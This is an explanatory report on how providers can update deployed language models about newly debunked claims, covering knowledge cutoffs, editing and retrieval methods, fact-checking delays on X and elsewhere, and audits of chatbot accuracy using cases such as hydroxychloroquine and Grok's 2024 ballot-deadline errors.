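# Keeping deployed language models current on newly debunked claims without retraining

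## What does it take to change what a deployed model treats as false?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the program predicts a very large body of text well. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is deployed, meaning that people can use it, but new false claims keep appearing. A claim is debunked when a competent body, such as a fact-checking organisation, a drug regulator or an election office, publicly finds it false. The published finding is called a verdict, and it can also be "true" or "unsettled". The weights don't reflect verdicts published after training, so the provider has to get corrections into the model's answers another way.

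### Weights, context and the knowledge cutoff

A model's answer draws on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from its weights alone. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training ended before the 2026 Winter Olympics and which therefore has no parametric knowledge of the final medal table. The answer also draws on the context, the text that the model reads when it answers. This includes the conversation so far, any pages retrieved by a search, and the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions at the start of every conversation. A context can now be so long that a few sentences of correction take up almost none of it. OpenAI's documentation page for one of its recent models, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists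 a maximum input of 922,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

A model's parametric knowledge stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a summary of that model's properties, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some domains. The effective cutoff for a given health claim could therefore be more than a year earlier than the official one.

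The obvious remedy is to train a new model on newer text, which developers do regularly, but this takes too long for a claim debunked today. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes pretraining on large datasets, then substantial post-training to make the model a useful assistant, then safety evaluations before release. GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives its launch date as 8 September, more than four months later (*GPT-6 Astra*). Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September with a cutoff of June (Anthropic, *Models overview*). With gaps of that size, a verdict published in early December 2026 would first reach users through a newly trained model between February and April 2027, at best. Old models also stay in service. AWS will not retire GPT-6 Astra before September 2027, when the model's parametric knowledge will be more than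 sixteen months old.

A provider could continue pretraining the existing model on each week's news, but *EtCon* (2025), a paper on model editing, describes continued pretraining as computationally expensive and impractical to do often at scale. *Moir* (2026), which proposes another editing method, describes the goal of the alternatives as a deployed model "absorbing corrections in minutes rather than months".

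How an out-of-date model goes wrong depends on whether the claim first circulated before or after its training cutoff. If the claim came after, the model learned nothing about it in training, and a provider can at least instruct the model to be cautious. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the published standing instructions for one of its models, tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about the period after June 2026 that it cannot check by searching. If the claim circulated before the cutoff but was debunked afterward, the training data may contain many copies of the claim and no refutation. An instruction to be cautious about recent events then helps much less, because nothing in the model's weights marks the claim as recent or disputed.

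The phrase "treats as false" describes how a model answers. Whether the model has beliefs is a separate, disputed question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses the view that a language model simulates the many writers in its training data, and that beliefs belong only to the writer it simulates in a given context. One right answer is weak evidence that a correction has worked, because if this view is even partly right, the correction could hold when a question reads like an encyclopedia entry and fail when it reads like a forum post.

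### Changed facts, fabrications and withdrawn findings

Research on editing usually writes a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines an edit as replacing the old object with a new one, which gives $(s, r, o^*)$. A change of chief executive fits this definition exactly, with $s$ as the company, $r$ as "chief executive", $o$ as the person who left and $o^*$ as the successor. The old answer was correct when the training text was written but is now out of date. The Fable 5.1 system prompt makes a correction of this sort by directing users to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the line run by another organisation, NEDA, no longer works.

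When a fabricated image is debunked, no new fact replaces the false one. Suppose that a picture of a burning power station spreads online and investigators establish that someone generated it with software. The true statement is only that the fire did not happen. A question like "How many people died in the fire?" then has no correct number as its answer, and a good reply rejects the premise. Hase and colleagues make the general point that a statement of the form "It is not the case that X" often leaves many possible worlds open, with no agreed way to pick the likeliest. They ask where the British prime minister would live if he or she no longer lived at 10 Downing Street. This matters more for some false claims than for others. Denying the invented fire just leaves things as they were before the picture appeared. But if a train really did derail and the false claim is that saboteurs caused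 it, the denial leaves the cause open, and the model has to say so without supplying another cause.

When experts reject a drug benefit they once accepted, it remains true that regulators authorised the drug and doctors prescribed it. A method that simply overwrites the old answer can lose this history. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) criticises existing editing methods in general for replacing the current belief and typically leaving the model unable to reason about the earlier state alongside the new one. Findings also weaken by degrees, so an update may need to lower the model's confidence in a claim. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing that it is 80% sure, and that changing one need not change the other.

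In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, contraction removes a sentence from a set of beliefs, expansion adds one and removes nothing, and revision adds one while removing others. Recording a new chief executive requires revision. So does a verdict of "false", where the added sentence is the claim's denial. A verdict of "unsettled" requires contraction, because the model should stop asserting the claim without asserting its opposite. An edit of the form $(s, r, o^*)$ cannot do this directly, because it must replace $o$ with something. The nearest substitute is to teach the model a new answer, such as "the evidence does not settle this".

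Hase and colleagues observe that almost all published tests of editing replace a model's correct output with a falsehood, though earlier work had found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes. Debunking requires correcting mistakes, so high success rates on these tests probably overstate how well the methods would work for it.

### The hydroxychloroquine claim

"Hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment for COVID-19" is a good test case because it is a withdrawn finding that people acted on. The drug, long prescribed for lupus and malaria, had prominent supporters early in the pandemic and, briefly, an emergency authorisation in the United States, before large trials found that it did not help patients in hospital. Models trained today have both the claim and its refutation in their training data. A model with a cutoff in the spring of 2020 would have had the claim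 without the refutation, and current models will be in the same position with the next claim of this sort.

A good update changes the direct answer and the advice that depends on it, such as whether someone with COVID-19 should ask for a prescription or whether a family should keep a supply at home. It preserves the fact that hydroxychloroquine treats lupus and malaria, and the corrected answer should give lupus patients no reason to stop taking it. The drug also inhibited the virus in some laboratory cell cultures, and some doctors prescribed it for COVID-19 in 2020. These facts remain true after the verdict, but an update can damage them more easily.

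### Where a correction can go

A provider can change the model's weights (its parameters) or the prompt it reads. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the choice this way. Retrieval and system-prompt notices change the prompt, while knowledge editing and incremental fine-tuning change the weights.

Retrieval changes the context for one question at a time. When a user asks about hydroxychloroquine, software searches the web or a database and places the best matches in the context before the model answers. A correction becomes available as soon as someone has published it and the search can find it. However, the search may return pages that repeat the debunked claim, or the model may give more weight to what it learned in training than to the pages. *RAG or Learning?* criticises most retrieval methods for assuming a largely static collection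 of documents. Such a method could give the model an early favourable article and a later refutation without indicating which supersedes the other.

A system-prompt notice adds the same few sentences to every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses its prompt to supply up-to-date information in its apps and revises it periodically, but the revisions do not reach developers who build on the model through its programming interface. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces a notice from the prompt of Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two other models in June 2026, and access returned on 1 July. These events came after the training data, so the model "knows about them only from this notice". The notice also instructs the model to check for newer information when it can search,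 in case the notice is out of date. A provider could handle hydroxychloroquine the same way. The drawback is that even conversations about cookery would include the text, and the list would grow with every new claim.

A variant called in-context knowledge editing leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues fill the prompt with examples that restate the new fact, reword the question, or show neighbouring facts that should stay the same. They distinguish this from retrieval by its purpose, which is to override one stored fact rather than supplement what the model has stored.

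Knowledge editing makes a small change to a model's weights to correct one fact. The editor supplies a prompt and the desired completion, and an algorithm computes a weight change that makes that completion likely. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of updating a model to complete a sentence about who holds the American presidency with the new president's name. Some algorithms first locate the layers that seem to store the association and rewrite those, while others train a second network to propose the change. The edited model can then use the correction without searching for it or having it in its context. But Hase and colleagues object that a typical edit request includes no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, whereas a verdict on a drug has an author, a date and reasons.

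Incremental fine-tuning continues a model's training on small batches of new text, such as a week's verdicts and the articles that explain them. It too changes what the model computes from its weights, but usually through many passages instead of a single prompt. One form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the developer generates many documents that presuppose the correction, such as news reports, patient leaflets and textbook pages, and trains the model on those. Editing and fine-tuning overlap. Yang and colleagues edit a model by fine-tuning one chosen part of the network, passing repeatedly over the whole set of corrections in small groups, whereas earlier editing work finished training on each correction before starting the next. They suggest that a provider either rerun this process whenever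 a correction arrives or save corrections up into batches, which is cheaper but slower.

### Six criteria for a good correction

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the three properties that the editing literature has traditionally checked: success on the original prompt, success on paraphrases, and no change on unrelated prompts. These checks are not enough for a provider that has to correct a public claim quickly and may have to reverse the correction. Methods that all get the model to answer the plain question correctly still differ on six further criteria.

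| Criterion | What to check in the hydroxychloroquine case |
|---|---|
| Speed | How long after the claim first spread widely does the model answer correctly? |
| Reach to reworded questions | "Does Plaquenil work against coronavirus?" (Plaquenil is a brand name for the drug) |
| Reach to consequences | "My father has COVID-19. Should he ask his doctor for hydroxychloroquine?" |
| Locality | "What do doctors prescribe hydroxychloroquine for?" |
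| Retention | Does the corrected answer survive a hundred later corrections? |
| Ease of undoing | Can the provider withdraw this correction and leave the others in place? |

The interval in the speed test is the correction delay, and the choice of method affects only part of it. Fact-checkers or researchers must first reach a verdict. The provider then has to notice the verdict and apply, test and release the change. Published comparisons of editing methods are little help in estimating even the computing time. Hase and colleagues knew of none that held the amount of computation equal across methods.

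Wang and colleagues use "generality" to cover both rewordings and logical consequences. It is better to separate them, because a model could learn to recognise every phrasing of the question and still recommend the drug to a patient. The changes that one altered fact should cause in others are called ripple effects, and testing for them requires someone to decide which other facts should change and how. Hase and colleagues show how hard this can be with the example of a newly discovered species. It is unclear how likely a model should think the species is to be venomous after learning that it is a vertebrate. Similarly, the hydroxychloroquine verdict should probably lower a model's confidence in chloroquine, a close chemical relative that people also promoted for COVID-19, but a test needs a definite label.

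Locality is strictly defined as $f'(q) = f(q)$ for every unrelated question $q$, where $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the corrected one. It measures damage, not accuracy, so by this standard a model that was wrong about an unrelated drug should stay wrong. The damage can also go well beyond neighbouring facts. *Moir* warns that when edits degrade a model's core abilities, such as reasoning or coding, this is a serious barrier to using them in deployed systems.

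New claims keep being debunked, so earlier edits have to last as later ones are added. *EvoEdit* (2025) tests this by making edits fifty at a time and, after each batch, repeating all the questions from earlier batches. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later training on unrelated material generally weakens earlier edits.

A provider has to undo a correction when the verdict changes or when the correction turns out to harm other answers. It can delete a notice from a system prompt and leave every other notice in place. If it edited the weights instead, it can restore a copy saved before the edit, but this also removes every later correction. For example, if the fortieth of a hundred successive corrections is wrong, restoring the weights from just before it means reapplying the last sixty.

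## How long do false claims circulate before they are debunked?

A faster update method shortens the time a provider takes to correct its model after a claim is debunked, but not the time it takes to debunk the claim. Its value therefore depends on how long debunking takes and how soon people stop asking about the claim. In the hydroxychloroquine case, it took months to find out whether the drug worked. When the chatbot Grok gave false ballot deadlines in 2024, the correct deadlines were already public, and the company was responsible for nearly all of the delay.

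### Hydroxychloroquine, February to June 2020

In February 2020, Chinese officials announced that chloroquine, a drug related to hydroxychloroquine, had helped patients with COVID-19 pneumonia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020), which later reviewed the evidence, describes the Chinese publication as a brief report on 100 patients with an unspecified comparison group. In March, a French team reported that hydroxychloroquine lowered the amount of virus in 20 patients over six days, but the team had not assigned patients to the drug at random. President Trump promoted the two drugs as a "game changer" (Law360, *Malaria Meds Don't Cure Virus, May Hinder Gilead Drug*, 2020).

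The right answer to "Does hydroxychloroquine work against COVID-19?" then changed several times in eleven weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Event | What a well-informed model would have answered |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | The FDA authorises emergency use in hospitals | Unproven, though the FDA allows limited use |
| 14 May | A randomised trial with 150 patients finds no faster clearance of the virus | Unproven, and the best evidence so far is discouraging |
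| 22 May | *The Lancet* publishes the Surgisphere paper | Unproven, and one very large study of hospital records reports more deaths |
| 4 June | Three of that paper's four authors retract it | Unproven, and nobody should rely on the retracted study |
| 5 June | The British RECOVERY trial announces its result | It does not help hospital patients |
| 15 June | The FDA revokes its authorisation | It does not help hospital patients, and US doctors have lost the emergency authorisation |

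For the March authorisation, US law required only that it be reasonable to believe the drug "may be effective", and the FDA restricted its use to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. A model's answer that "the FDA has found that it works" would have been wrong even on the day of the announcement.

In the May trial, doctors gave 75 patients hydroxychloroquine on top of standard care and 75 patients standard care alone. The virus became undetectable in 53 patients in the first group, after a median of 8 days, and in 56 in the second, after a median of 7. This was good evidence about the drug's effect on the virus but little evidence about deaths, a gap the Surgisphere paper seemed to fill. Mehra and colleagues used records that the company Surgisphere said it had collected from about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, and they reported higher death rates among those who took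 the drugs. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial. Outside researchers then questioned the data, Surgisphere would not release the full records to independent reviewers, and the paper was retracted 13 days after publication. The next day, the RECOVERY investigators announced that 25.7% of their patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, against 23.5% of those on usual care, a difference that chance could explain.

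The FDA revoked the authorisation partly because of new trials and partly because it had re-examined old laboratory work. Hydroxychloroquine had inhibited the virus in cell cultures at concentrations that seemed achievable in patients. In a reassessment submitted on 15 May, a month before the revocation, FDA pharmacologists objected that these concentrations referred to drug in the fluid around the cells and should be compared with free drug in a patient's plasma. On that comparison, the authorised doses were well below what was needed, and a sufficient dose would have been toxic. The FDA also let patients who had already started the drug in hospital finish their treatment if their doctors thought it necessary, an exception that a simple correction would have left out.

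The authorisation lasted 79 days, and its revocation came about four months after the Chinese announcement. No update method could have added the finding that the drug does not help hospital patients before 5 June, because nobody had established it. But the claim that the drug worked could have been labelled "unsettled" from February, so a provider could have corrected a model that stated it without qualification. A provider that had rushed to add the Surgisphere result would have had to remove it two weeks later.

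Findings also stay in reference works long after they are retracted. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) followed 762 problematic citations of retracted papers and estimated a median of 1,344 days before an editor corrected them. In the health sciences the median was 1,846 days, about five years. A model that looks things up on Wikipedia or trains on it may therefore keep receiving retracted findings presented as valid.

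### Grok and the ballot deadlines, July and August 2024

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, repeated false information about US ballot deadlines for ten days, from 21 to 31 July 2024. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race on 21 July, people were sharing an answer from Grok that listed nine states where the deadline for putting candidates on the ballot had supposedly passed. In all nine, the parties could still change their candidates. Five states' chief election officials described the episode in a letter to Musk on 5 August (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but the officials said screenshots of the answer reached millions of people.

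The letter therefore came after X had fixed this particular answer. The officials wanted to prevent the next wrong answer. They asked X to direct anyone who asked about elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by election officials, and noted that OpenAI had already set this up for ChatGPT. X told Minnesota on 21 August that it had made a similar change. According to a press release from the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), Grok would now direct people who used election-related terms to Vote.gov, a federal site. Fernando (2024) reported for the Associated Press that a line pointing users to Vote.gov appeared before Grok's answer.

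| Step | Time since the first false answers |
|---|---|
| Company corrects the ballot-deadline answer | 10 days |
| Officials write to Musk | 15 days |
| X reports the general change to Minnesota | 31 days |

Nobody had to investigate, since state law set the deadlines and the election offices knew them. How the company spent the ten days is less clear. The officials say it delayed even after learning of the error, but they don't say when it learned, and they were complaining about the company, so their account may be one-sided. If the company took a few days to notice the error, the remedy would be different than if it noticed quickly but took a few days to act. A faster way to update the model would not help in either case.

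Unlike correcting the nine deadlines, pointing users to Vote.gov also covers election claims nobody has made yet. But users must visit the site and find the answer themselves, and the pointer depends on how they word their question. "Is it too late for Kamala Harris in Ohio?" might not contain any term on the list.

### How long fact-checkers take

Most claims fall between these cases, with no law to look up and no need for a clinical trial. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories that other researchers had recorded on X around the 2022 US midterm elections. Starting from the stories let them count those that fact-checkers never took up, which a study that starts from an archive of fact-checks cannot do. They found fact-checks for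 only 63 stories (47%). For those 63, the median fact-check came four days after the story's first post, when on average 79% of the posts that would ever repeat the story had already appeared.

Coverage was also uneven. Fact-checkers checked all nine stories about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting, the category closest to Grok's false deadlines. These figures probably make the supply of fact-checks look worse than it was. Wack and colleagues counted only pages that called themselves fact-checks, came from sources with good credibility ratings and appeared among Google's first ten results, so a correction on a county election office's website would not have counted. They also measured delays from the first post, which can be well before a story spreads widely.

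Indian fact-checkers worked at a similar pace in 2021. They ran tiplines, WhatsApp numbers to which people can forward suspicious messages. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) reports an average of 2.92 days between the first tip about a claim and the published fact-check, with about 94% finished within four days. Claims in English took 2.15 days and those in Telugu 3.2. These figures exclude the unknown time a claim had circulated before the first tip. Of 580 text claims, 384 ended in a residual category that included "inconclusive" and "out of scope", so most of the work produced no verdict that a model provider could pass on.

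### How long Community Notes take

Community Notes, X's own fact-checking system, is quicker. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) examined 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The notes X showed appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 15.3 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. The averages were 61.4 and 65.7 hours, so a minority of notes take many days.

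Chuai and colleagues found that posts that later carried a Community Note took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, estimates that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time a note appears. Later notes also prevent fewer reposts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a note attached within the first 12 hours prevented an estimated 673 reposts per post. The estimate fell to 285 for notes attached between 12 and 23 hours, and to 2 for those attached after 47 hours, which was not statistically different from zero.

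Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that raters agreed on whether a note was helpful or unhelpful for only 11.5% of notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a similar result for health-related notes, 87.9% of which were never rated either way. The first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and another 7.2 hours to receive a rating.

Ordinary users often dispute a post in the replies well before a Community Note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first such reply came after a median of six minutes. But 79% of the comparison posts, for which nobody had written or requested a note, also drew a disputing reply within two hours. The number of disputing replies is more informative. By the time the first note typically appears, posts that later carried a public note had an average of 70, against about 9 for the comparison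 posts. A burst of disputing replies could reasonably prompt a provider to look for evidence, but it would be reckless to treat it as proof that the post is false.

Almost all of these delays predate September 2025, when X began letting AI programs propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the most active program, which they built as members of X's Community Notes team. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed publicly. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes shown each day rose by 86%.

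Miller and colleagues don't report how long readers now wait for a note, but the wait can be roughly estimated from two medians. Half of the posts in the widest feed available to AI writers appear there within about three hours of publication. In the older data of Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours after they were written to get enough ratings. If rating hasn't sped up, a typical AI-written note would appear nine or ten hours after the post. The medians come from different datasets, so this estimate could easily be off by several hours, but it suggests that volunteers' ratings now account for more of the delay than writing does.

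*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than notes on other topics. A provider that copied every note into its model on the day X displayed it would later have to withdraw many of them.

### Who supplies the verdicts

A provider normally relies on others to investigate claims: regulators for drugs, election offices for voting rules, and fact-checking organisations for most of the rest. Many fact-checkers publish their findings in ClaimReview, a standard format that adds to the web page a machine-readable record of the claim, who made it and the rating. Software can then collect thousands of verdicts without interpreting the articles.

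The supply of fact-checks has become less secure since 2025. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reports that Google phased out ClaimReview in its search results in June 2025. Google said people did not commonly use the feature, although by its own figures it had displayed fact-checks more than 120 million times in six months in the European Union alone. Google also stopped funding Full Fact and did not renew its support for two international funds, to which it had given about £38 million since 2013. In the United States, Meta has replaced its fact-checking programme with community notes. Full Fact has a stake in this dispute because it lost funding, but the decisions are on the public record.

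ClaimReview records are still available in bulk. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test collection for automated fact-checking, drew on all the records that Google and Data Commons made available up to the end of 2025. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) shows that Google's fact-check database was still indexing them in May 2026. But publishers who fill in the format are no longer rewarded with a prominent place in search results. If they stop filling it in, a provider that relies on the feed will see fewer verdicts, with no obvious sign that any are missing.

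Community notes can't fully replace fact-checkers because many notes rely on their work. According to Full Fact, a third of notes use a fact-check as a primary source. The system is also open to manipulation. Full Fact cites an investigation by the news outlet Indicator, which found that five users worked together during the 2024 British general election to get notes removed from accounts linked to the Conservative Party.

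Officials can sometimes shorten the delay by publishing information early. After a car drove into a crowd at a parade in Liverpool in May 2025, Merseyside Police released the suspect's nationality and ethnicity sooner than they normally would, to forestall rumours. Less than a year earlier, after the Southport attack, false claims about the attacker's identity had spread widely before any verified information was available. Police can't always release such details early, because British law on contempt of court limits what they may publish before a trial.

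Fact-checkers often find that a claim is misleading rather than false. Before the English local elections of May 2026, Full Fact looked at party leaflets from the first two weeks of April and found more than 50 with a chart or graphic. At least 14 gave no reliable evidence for a claim about how local people were likely to vote, or were misleading in some other way. Several used national polls to argue that a rival party couldn't win in a particular ward. A database that labels claims only "true" or "false" couldn't record the right verdict on such a leaflet, which is that its figures don't support its conclusion.

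### How many questions can a correction still reach?

Suppose that people ask chatbots about a claim most often on the day it breaks and that the rate of questions then halves at regular intervals. If $h$ is the half-life and $q_0$ the initial rate, the rate after time $t$ is

$$q(t) = q_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}.$$

The share of all questions that come after a correction with delay $T$ is the area under this curve beyond $T$ divided by the whole area, which works out as

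$$S(T) = 2^{-T/h}.$$

If questions about a false claim have a half-life of one day, a correction reaches 84% of them if it arrives after six hours, 50% after one day, and less than 1% after seven days. The one-day half-life is an assumption, and these percentages depend heavily on it.

| Correction delay | Half-life 6.25 hours | Half-life 1 day | Half-life 7 days | Half-life 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
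| 6 hours | 51% | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 day | 7% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 4 days | under 0.1% | 6% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 days | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 50% | 85% |
| 10 days | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 37% | 79% |

Chuai and colleagues measured the shortest half-life, for reposts. It implies that 81% of the activity on a post is over after 15 hours, close to the review's estimate of 80%. A whole story lasts longer than any one post about it. Wack and colleagues' figures, four days and 79% of posts already shared, imply a half-life of about 1.8 days if the decline was exponential, but this is only a rough guide because it pairs a median with an average. Questions to chatbots may follow a different pattern, but audits of chatbots test their answers and don't measure how often people ask.

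The formula also separates the two parts of the delay. If the verdict takes time $V$ and the provider takes a further time $P$, then

$$2^{-(V+P)/h} = 2^{-V/h} \cdot 2^{-P/h},$$

so the provider's delay removes the same proportion of the remaining questions however long the verdict took. With a one-day half-life, a method that takes an hour loses only 3% of them compared with an instant one. A provider that saves up its corrections and applies them once a week loses far more. If verdicts arrive evenly through the week, it reaches only 20% of the questions that immediate updates would have reached. With a half-life of seven days this rises to 72%, and with thirty days to 92%. Weekly updates are therefore a serious handicap for a breaking rumour and a fairly minor one for a belief that lasts for months.

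Real claims don't fade this neatly. Some have to be corrected before a deadline. During a by-election in the Welsh constituency of Caerphilly in October 2025, Full Fact saw false claims about the result circulate while people were still voting. A correction the next morning would have been too late for those voters, whatever the half-life. Other claims grow for weeks before they fade. The March authorisation, the May paper and its retraction each drew new interest to hydroxychloroquine, so a formula that puts the peak on the first day would undervalue a correction in June.

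Debunked claims can also recur. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a rival network, over two weeks for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in one week of May 2026. They found 140 of them. Of the 916 matching posts, 48% appeared after X had shown a helpful note on the same claim. If claims faded as fast as single posts do, a note that arrived after the 18.1 hours that Chuai and colleagues report would precede only about 13% of the activity. The comparison is loose, because Arora and colleagues searched for the most similar posts and warn that their sample can't show how common recurrence is in general. Still, it is evidence that a claim can keep circulating long after the posts that first carried it have faded. Full Fact also finds that claims about hospital waiting lists and unemployment figures keep returning however often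 it corrects them. When a claim recurs like this, a provider that responds weeks late can still correct the answers to many of the questions people will ask.

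## How do chatbots now answer questions about claims that have just been debunked?

Chatbots with web search now reject most prominent false claims once fact-checks are online. They seem less reliable in the hours before a fact-check appears, when many of their mistakes concern fake or miscaptioned pictures. Failure rates in audits range from 1% to 57%, largely because auditors ask different kinds of questions and count different things as failures.

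### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact ran the most direct test. In February 2026, its reporters began writing neutral questions that a reader might ask about claims they were checking. They put each question to five models just before publishing their article and again afterward. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after it. Several models often made the same mistake, so counting each model's wrong answers separately gives 60 before publication and 7 afterwards. Grok gave 23 of the 60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 7, the fewest of any model.

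The drop from 60 to 7 is encouraging, but it can't be treated as a success rate because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked or whether it repeated all of them. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again, and other outlets may have covered the claim in the meantime. The best evidence that the fact-checks helped comes from answers that cited them. Grok cited one when it corrected itself about an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances, and so did a Gemini model that had accepted an invented confrontation in the House of Commons.

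Four of the five models initially accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. After a fact-check was published, Grok used it and answered correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro still called the image real. A provider would need to know whether the Gemini models' search missed the article or the models retrieved it but did not use it.

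Grok also replaced one error with another. When asked whether Britain had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, it correctly said no but attributed to him a remark he had not made. After the fact-check came out, Grok dropped the remark but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor. A test for only the original mistake would have counted this as a successful correction.

Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which could matter a great deal if a model couldn't open the post and had to judge a picture from the words around it. OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the apps that most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its own website "consistently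 debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, presumably when many of the fact-checks had been online for weeks, so the result is weak evidence of how the website would have answered on the first day.

### Claims that fact-checkers have already covered

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the narrative was true. For example, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumed that Ukraine had attacked a historic site that Russia had shelled. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put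 all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

On average the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR's fairly strict standard required an answer to reject the claim at the start, analyse the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

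NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the narrative at all. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine needed only one sound link to pass and a user might have clicked on a different one.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, which removed the false answers but did not supply correct ones. Google disputed the method, saying that such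 queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links.

NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 narratives, and some had been circulating for seven months. The three-quarters figure therefore measures how chatbots perform after a claim has been fact-checked, and is little evidence of how they perform on the day it first appears.

Chatbots do better still with older and more famous claims. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, put leading questions about election controversies in ten US states to six models in June 2026. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the 300 English answers and affirmed it in 1%. Most of the other answers were ambiguous. The models did worse on vaguer allegations, and five of the six failed to refute one about ballot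 harvesting (collecting other people's postal votes) in North Carolina. The researchers think the models depend heavily on past news coverage and fact-checks, and warn that the result may not hold for emerging or very local claims.

Researchers at the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, reached a similar result by posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioning the chatbots' answers. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, discusses the findings with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, but one response in three contained a factual error. The chatbots were also bad at recognising AI-generated images, including ones they had made.

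Norden is fairly hopeful about new claims, because most election rumours reuse old themes such as rigged machines or ballots that appear after the polls close. A model that recognises the theme can point out that earlier versions were false. But the theme alone doesn't show whether something went wrong at a particular polling station last night, and a model that dismissed every such report would eventually dismiss a true one.

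### NewsGuard's audits since 2024

NewsGuard's own audits go back further and have produced the most quoted figures. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard sells data about false claims and unreliable sites to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need such data. Its method therefore deserves a close look, and is simple enough to check.

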